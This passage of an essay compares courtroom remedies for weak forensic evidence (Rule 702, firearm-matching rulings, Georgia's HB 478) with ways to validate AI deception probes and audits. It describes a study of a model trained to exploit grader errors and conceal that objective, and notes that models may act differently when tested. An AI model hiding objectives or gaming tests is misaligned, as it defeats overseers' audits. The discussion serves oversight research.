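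## Which remedies worked in court, and what would they look like for AI?

Courts and rule-makers have tried several remedies for lax screening of prosecution experts. Judges began to restrict what some firearms examiners may tell a jury after the judges had measured error rates and scientists who could explain them. There is much less evidence that rewriting Rule 702 had any effect. Nobody appears to have repeated Risinger's comparison of civil and criminal rulings since the rule changed in 2023, so even the more successful remedies may have improved particular rulings without closing the gap between the two.

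### Rewriting the rule

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) traces the amendment to a phone call in 2016. Capra is a law professor who drafts proposals for the committee on federal evidence rules. Eric Lander, a geneticist, called him while helping to lead a review of forensic science for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Lander wanted the committee to publish an official note on the reliability of forensic testimony. Capra told him that the committee could attach notes only to rule changes, so Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" to allow one.

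Capra drafted a new rule for forensic experts instead. He numbered it 707, the number the committee later gave to its unrelated draft on AI evidence. Besides meeting the requirements of Rule 702, the proponent would have had to prove that:

- studies had shown the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use;
- tests had shown that this expert could apply it reliably, and the expert had done so;
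- the expert stated accurately, on the basis of adequate data, what a match meant.

The committee rejected the draft. Members thought judges would struggle to tell its requirements from those of Rule 702, and they saw no clear definition of "forensic". They also worried about how it would look to single out forensic experts, given the institutions that supported them, including the Justice Department.

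Capra's next draft would have barred every expert from overstating a conclusion. He had found overstatement by forensic experts in about 25 percent of reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department asked the committee to wait because the department was writing its own guidelines for examiners. Those guidelines forbid claims of a zero error rate but let an examiner announce a "source identification". Capra heard four explanations of how this differs from a match and never understood the difference. The guidelines also don't bind state examiners, who often testify about firearms in federal cases. But the department has great influence over the evidence rules, and only one amendment to them has passed over its objection since 1996.

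In the end the committee made a small change to requirement (d). It now requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method, where before it required that the expert had reliably applied the method. Under an official note, forensic experts who use subjective methods should avoid claiming complete certainty, and judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

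The amendment's other change, the explicit "more likely than not" burden, came from a separate complaint that judges were ignoring requirements added in 2000. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (Garrett, Scurich and Tucker, 2024) attributes the amendment specifically to the committee's concern about forensic rulings, while Capra describes more mixed origins. The difference matters because companies' lawyers challenge experts much more readily than public defenders do, so a stricter burden could mostly hurt injured plaintiffs. If lawyers challenged 400 plaintiffs' experts and 20 prosecution experts, and the new wording led judges to exclude an extra 10 percent of each group, plaintiffs would lose 40 more experts and prosecutors would lose two more.

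There is little early evidence of what the amendment did. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed rulings from its first months and concluded, from examples rather than a count, that courts were setting "a slightly higher bar" for forensic experts who match tool marks. The firm also quoted a federal judge in California who wrote in 2024, in a lawsuit against a medical-device company, that the amendment was not the "sea change" the defendants claimed. Judges had been getting stricter with firearms examiners for years before the amendment took effect, so it didn't necessarily cause a stricter ruling in 2024.

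The amendment mostly restates requirements that judges already had to apply. Capra admits that when courts failed to follow an earlier amendment, the committee responded by writing another.

The AI equivalent would be a written reliability standard that everyone accepts before anyone sees the results. Capra's rejected draft is a better template for it than the amendment that passed. A developer with a deception probe would have to publish studies of the probe on the kind of lie in question, show that its own staff can run it properly, and limit its conclusion to what the error rates support. For example, the developer could report that the probe raised no flags and that it misses one known lie in five, but could not conclude that the model is honest.

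Fixing the standard in advance also prevents a party from quietly lowering it. Suppose a regulator will accept a probe only if it catches all of 59 known lies. A probe with a true miss rate of 5 percent would pass with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent. If the developer can always persuade the regulator to discard one missed lie as a faulty example, that probability rises to about 20 percent. The example may be faulty, but the developer should have checked for that before running the test.

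The amendment's history is also a reason to be careful about who writes the standard for AI. Developers know the most about these methods and will take part in every discussion of them, as the Justice Department did with the evidence rules. They could offer internal guidelines in place of enforceable requirements, and a committee that depends on their cooperation might accept the offer.

### Outside scientific review

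When Seaman wrote in 2013, the National Academies' 2009 report had not visibly changed rulings on handwriting. Scientific criticism had more effect on firearm matching, in which an examiner compares the marks on a bullet or cartridge case from a crime scene with those on one fired from a suspect's gun. The field's usual method is to declare an identification when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". It sets no minimum number of matching marks, and the 2009 report criticised it for lacking a precisely defined process.

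In 2016 the President's advisers examined the experiments behind the method. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (Garrett, Tucker, Scurich and colleagues, 2023) reports that the advisers found most studies had asked examiners to sort a set of bullets, which let the examiners work by elimination. Only one study, by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, had a suitable design. Its examiners wrongly reported a match about 1 percent of the time. The advisers thought one good study was not enough to establish that the method was valid.

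Even the 1 percent figure depends on how one counts the many comparisons that examiners called inconclusive. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns. They wrongly match ten, correctly rule out 650 and call 340 inconclusive. Their error rate is 1 percent if inconclusive comparisons count as correct, 1.5 percent if they are left out, and 35 percent if they count as mistakes.

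The FBI and the Ames Laboratory later ran a second study. The published part reported a false-match rate below 1 percent. But Garrett, Tucker and colleagues point out that in an unpublished part, examiners who looked at the same items again changed their conclusions 21 to 38 percent of the time. Two examiners looking at the same items disagreed 32 to 69 percent of the time.

Judges responded slowly. Garrett, Tucker and colleagues collected more than a century of rulings on firearm matching, more than half of them from after 2010. Challenges surged after the advisers' report, but most failed. The claims judges allowed examiners to make changed more, as these rulings show.

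| Ruling | What the examiner could tell the jury |
|---|---|
| *United States v. Monteiro* (federal, 2006) | A match to "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" |
| *United States v. Tibbs* (District of Columbia, 2019) | The gun "cannot be excluded" as the source |
| *People v. Ross* (New York, 2020) | Only features shared by a whole type of gun |
| *Abruquah v. State* (Maryland, 2023) | The bullets are consistent or inconsistent with the gun |
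| *People v. Winfield* (Illinois, 2023) | Nothing |

In *Tibbs*, the judge held an extensive hearing at which research scientists explained why the studies did not show low error rates. *Abruquah* carried more authority because it came from a state's highest court. The examiner had told the jury, without qualification, that bullets from a murder scene came from the defendant's gun. The court held that the research did not support such a strong conclusion and ordered a new trial. Maryland had replaced *Frye* with *Daubert* only in 2020, in a lawsuit over lead paint, so the new test may have contributed to the ruling along with the new science.

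These restrictions can matter a great deal if jurors understand them. Suppose one gun in five in the area would leave the same general type of marks. Evidence that the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded" then has a likelihood ratio of 5, because the marks are certain to appear if that gun fired the bullet and have a 20 percent chance of appearing if another gun did. A declared match with a false-match rate of 1 percent could have a ratio of nearly 100. But jurors may hear "consistent with" as a modest way of saying "match". Risinger makes this objection to letting handwriting examiners describe similarities.

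The rulings that Garrett, Tucker and colleagues collected are also mostly written appeals decisions, so they can't show how often trial judges impose such limits. But they show that judges can depart from a century of precedent when someone gives them newer and better evidence. Outside review is therefore the remedy that acts most directly on the habit of treating past admission as proof of reliability.

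The Justice Department disputed the advisers' report. In 2017 it also let a national commission on forensic science expire, according to *Up to the Courts*, and set up an internal group to write guidelines for testimony. Many forensic scientists objected that the advisers included no active forensic scientists and could not judge methods they had never practised. The objection was understandable, but people who aren't firearms examiners can still count how often examiners are wrong.

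Public AI institutes could review interpretability methods in a similar way. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have done something like this for studies of scheming. Reviewers of deception probes would check how often the probes catch lies the model wasn't instructed to tell, and whether two teams who label the same feature agree on what it means.

Forensic reviewers had an easier job in one respect, because firearms examiners keep much the same method for decades, whereas researchers train a new probe for each model. By the time an institute had reviewed one probe, the developer might have replaced both the probe and the model. The institute would do better to review the procedure for validating probes, then check a sample of new ones. It would also need access to the models, which the British institute has no legal power to demand. The forensic commission's closure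 suggests that a government can also close a review body whose findings it dislikes.

### Helping the weaker side test the evidence

DNA evidence improved partly because defendants could afford to attack it. In the 1989 New York case *People v. Castro*, the prosecution said that blood on the defendant's watch came from a victim. Eric Lander, one of the defence's experts, showed that the laboratory had not followed its own rule for declaring a match. Experts from both sides then met without the lawyers and agreed that the data were not good enough to support the laboratory's conclusion.

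The judge excluded the match but accepted that DNA testing could be reliable in principle. He also listed what laboratories should hand over before future hearings, including their raw images, notes and quality-control records. The National Academies published reports on DNA evidence in 1992 and 1996, and a 1994 law required the FBI to set quality standards for DNA laboratories. The science would probably have improved anyway, but the court fights exposed poor work that laboratories had been selling as routine.

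Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was a victim's. The laboratory had given the right answer without good enough evidence for it. Excluding weak evidence can therefore keep a correct answer out of court, and a correct answer in one case doesn't validate a method.

The DNA disputes also make it harder to measure success by exclusion rates. Judges had more reason to exclude DNA evidence while laboratories were making elementary mistakes, and could properly admit more of it once the laboratories improved. A low exclusion rate may therefore mean that nobody has tested the evidence, or that opponents tested it thoroughly and the laboratories fixed the problems those opponents found.

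Abebe, Hardt, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, propose a way for defendants to test forensic programs. A company usually reports how well its program does on average, over test cases that it chose. Under their proposal, the defence would choose conditions that resemble its own case and search among them for the ones in which the program does worst. If e(c) is the program's error rate under condition c, the company reports an average of e(c), while the defence looks for

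max e(c), over all conditions c that are relevant to the case

This method carries over well to probes. Suppose a developer tests a probe on 900 lies about geography and 100 lies about money, and it misses 2 percent of the geography lies and 60 percent of the money lies. Its overall miss rate is 7.8 percent, or 78 of the 1,000 lies. For a man who lost his savings by following a chatbot's advice, the relevant miss rate is the 60 percent for lies about money.

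A search for the worst case can be unfair too. If the defence tries hundreds of conditions with a few examples in each, the program will do badly in some of them by chance. Whoever runs the search should retest the worst condition on new examples. The defence also has to be able to run the program many times, although it may not need the source code. Abebe and colleagues recognise that the legal system puts obstacles in the way of such testing. Even with a method for testing the software, someone still has to pay for the work.

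AI critics need access to a model's activations as well as permission to run it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary, and their value depends on terms that have to be settled separately.

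An embedded evaluator could run a critic's probe on the developer's model without giving the critic the model. That would let critics gather the evidence they need to obtain access, which they otherwise couldn't gather without already having access. But it works only if evaluators are allowed to take requests from critics and publish unwelcome results. Like hired auditors, evaluators would also be less independent if the developer chose and paid them.

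Money and access address one of the best-supported causes of the courtroom gap, weak defence challenges. They also make the other remedies more effective. For example, the 2009 and 2016 reports were public, but the judge in *Tibbs* needed scientists to explain them at a long hearing.

### Blind tests with known answers

A proficiency test gives an examiner samples whose source the testers know. Accredited forensic laboratories must run these tests every year, usually with material from commercial suppliers. The results sometimes affect rulings. In *United States v. Cloud* (2021), a federal judge found a firearms examiner unqualified to testify and emphasised the examiner's failure on a proficiency test.

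Examiners who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so scientific groups have asked laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework. *Up to the Courts* reports promising results from a few laboratories that had tried this by 2017, but the tests were hard to arrange. The paperwork with real samples often describes the crime and the police agency, and examiners may talk to the investigators, so a fake case is easy to spot.

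Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on people who audit AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that graded its answers during training, including by exploiting that system's known errors. The model would not openly admit this objective. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

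This result is good evidence that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence that greater access helped them. If access had no effect and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the internals and the training data, so their success does not show how much the interpretability methods contributed.

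The audit shares a flaw with the firearms studies that the President's advisers criticised. All four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective. In *Cloud*, the judge objected that examiners doing real casework cannot know that "a true match is somewhere in front of them". Auditors of a new model likewise can't assume that it has a hidden objective. If every model in a test has a planted objective, the test measures how often auditors miss it, but not how often they report a hidden objective in a model that has none, so a team that reported one every time would get a perfect score.

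A better test would mix altered and unaltered models. It would be equally useful to developers and critics, because it would measure both misses, which weaken safety claims, and false alarms, which weaken risk claims.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiments suggest that a model can behave differently because someone is testing it, a problem forensic laboratories don't have with bullets. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because the researchers who plant it have to write training material about it. Good results on planted objectives are therefore a minimum requirement for an audit method, but they don't establish how well it works on a model without a planted objective.

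Like outside review, blind tests give a decision-maker something better to rely on than past acceptance. They also make it harder to favour a trusted party, because anyone who runs the method, whether company or critic, has to accept the same published error rates.

### Openly separate standards

Seaman recommended that other states consider copying Georgia and screening experts less strictly in criminal cases, a remedy that seems to make the problem worse. In 2013 Georgia applied the Daubert test in civil cases, as it had since 2005, but kept a more lenient test in criminal ones. In criminal cases, its courts asked whether a scientific technique had "reached a scientific stage of verifiable certainty", and they did not require new proof for a technique already in common use.

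Seaman agreed with Risinger that prosecutors should ideally face the highest standard, but wrote that "this is never going to happen". Appeals courts rarely overturn decisions to admit forensic evidence, and prosecutors tell judges that losing it would cripple their cases. She argued that if judges won't apply the Daubert test to such evidence, it is more honest not to claim that it has passed. Judges could tell jurors that nobody has shown a technique to be scientific. In 1995 a federal judge in New York did this with handwriting examiners, whose expertise he called "practical, rather than scientific". Defendants would benefit from the same lenient test when they called their own experts, and forensic examiners might do better research to avoid a warning that their techniques are unproven as science.

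When Georgia's highest court upheld the state's two-track system in 2008, Justice Hunstein wrote in dissent that there was "no rational reason" to screen evidence less strictly when a person's life and liberty were at stake than when only property was.

Georgia's experience gives little support to Seaman's hope that a lenient standard would be a candid one. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, keeps a database of rulings that includes a Georgia case in which the court saw no need for a hearing on firearm matching because the state's courts had long accepted it. The court relied on precedent under the lenient test, just as courts had under the strict one. The lenient test's name, "verifiable certainty", was also misleading because it sounds more demanding than anything in *Daubert*.

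Georgia has since dropped its separate rule for criminal cases. Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 478* (2022) extended the Daubert test to those cases and repealed the law that made expert opinions in them "always" admissible. The change applies to any motion made, or hearing or trial begun, on or after 1 July 2022. One motive was consistency between civil and criminal cases, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Georgia General Assembly Passes HB 478* (2022). The legislature adopted nearly the same wording that Rule 702 then had, which the federal committee was already rewriting because judges did not follow it.

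A drunk-driving case soon tested the new law. Misty Garrison had crashed a truck into a utility pole, and a trooper gave her the roadside eye test. At her trial in August 2022, he told the jury that this test was the most scientifically proven one and that she had shown all six signs of impairment. Her lawyer began a Daubert challenge, but the judge overruled him mid-sentence. The prosecution had offered no evidence about the test's reliability.

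In *Garrison v. The State* (2024), the Georgia Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have applied the new *Daubert* standard. The court refused to treat the error as harmless, because the eye test was the strongest evidence that Garrison was impaired. It sent the case back for a proper ruling, and Garrison will get a new trial only if the judge decides the testimony should have been excluded. The court did not find the eye test unreliable. It noted that no reported Georgia decision had assessed the test under *Daubert*, although under the old standard judges could accept its reliability without any proof.

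*Garrison* is better evidence for changing the rule than anything yet available on the federal amendment, because the new law clearly changed the outcome of the appeal. This may be because Georgia replaced its test, while the federal committee restated the one it had. Georgia's highest court has also enforced the new approach. In a 2023 civil case, it rejected lower courts' view that an investigating police officer is presumptively qualified as an expert, according to Mealey's *Georgia Supreme Court* (2023). That presumption made explicit the trust in police that may explain some of the gap between civil and criminal cases elsewhere. But we can't tell from two decisions what Georgia's trial judges do every day, and the judge in Garrison's case could still admit the eye test after a short hearing.

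An AI regulator could be as candid as Seaman without adopting her lenient standard. It could require the same reliability check for every probe and say openly that a general release needs more proof than a short delay does. It could also label results that have not passed the check as exploratory, so that readers don't assume a result has been validated because it appears in a system card. But decision-makers might ignore the label. If a company's board releases a model the day after reading an exploratory result that it is safe, the label will only have made a weak check look more credible.

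### Published reasons

Researchers could find the gap because many judges explained their rulings in writing. Written opinions can preserve a bad precedent, but they also helped change later rulings. In *Green*, Judge Gertner refused to let an examiner claim a match to the exclusion of every other gun in the world. Other federal judges gradually followed her, and the FBI eventually gave up the phrase.

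CSAFE's database is a practical template for AI. For each ruling on firearm matching, it records who offered the expert, what standard the court applied, whether it held a hearing, and what it decided and why. A similar register for interpretability evidence would record each claim, its error rates, and what the decision-maker did and why.

The register would have to include claims that the decision-maker rejected or ignored. Otherwise it would have the same selection effect as published appeals. Developers could object that publishing the reasons would reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model. A regulator could partly answer that objection by publishing the error rates and the decision while keeping the details of the probe private.

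A duty to publish reasons doesn't guarantee good reasons. In *Crisp*, the court explained its decision on fingerprints at length but cited no studies of their reliability. Publication makes uneven treatment visible, but someone still has to look for it and have the power to object. Publishing reasons may still be the first remedy to adopt for AI, because without a record of decisions nobody can tell whether the other remedies are working.

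### Reducing the cost of saying no

None of these remedies removes a judge's fear of freeing a guilty person, or a company's wish to release its product on time. Better estimates of error rates might even make the judge's decision harder, by showing that the evidence is weak in a case where the prosecution depends on it.

The firearms rulings suggest a partial remedy. Judges have been far more willing to limit what examiners say than to exclude them, presumably because a limit leaves the prosecution with a witness. A decision-maker who can only approve or block an AI model has no such middle option. They might take a critic's evidence more seriously if they could respond with a two-week delay, a release to a small group of users or an order for another test. These responses are less drastic, so decision-makers have less reason to overstate or understate the strength of the evidence.
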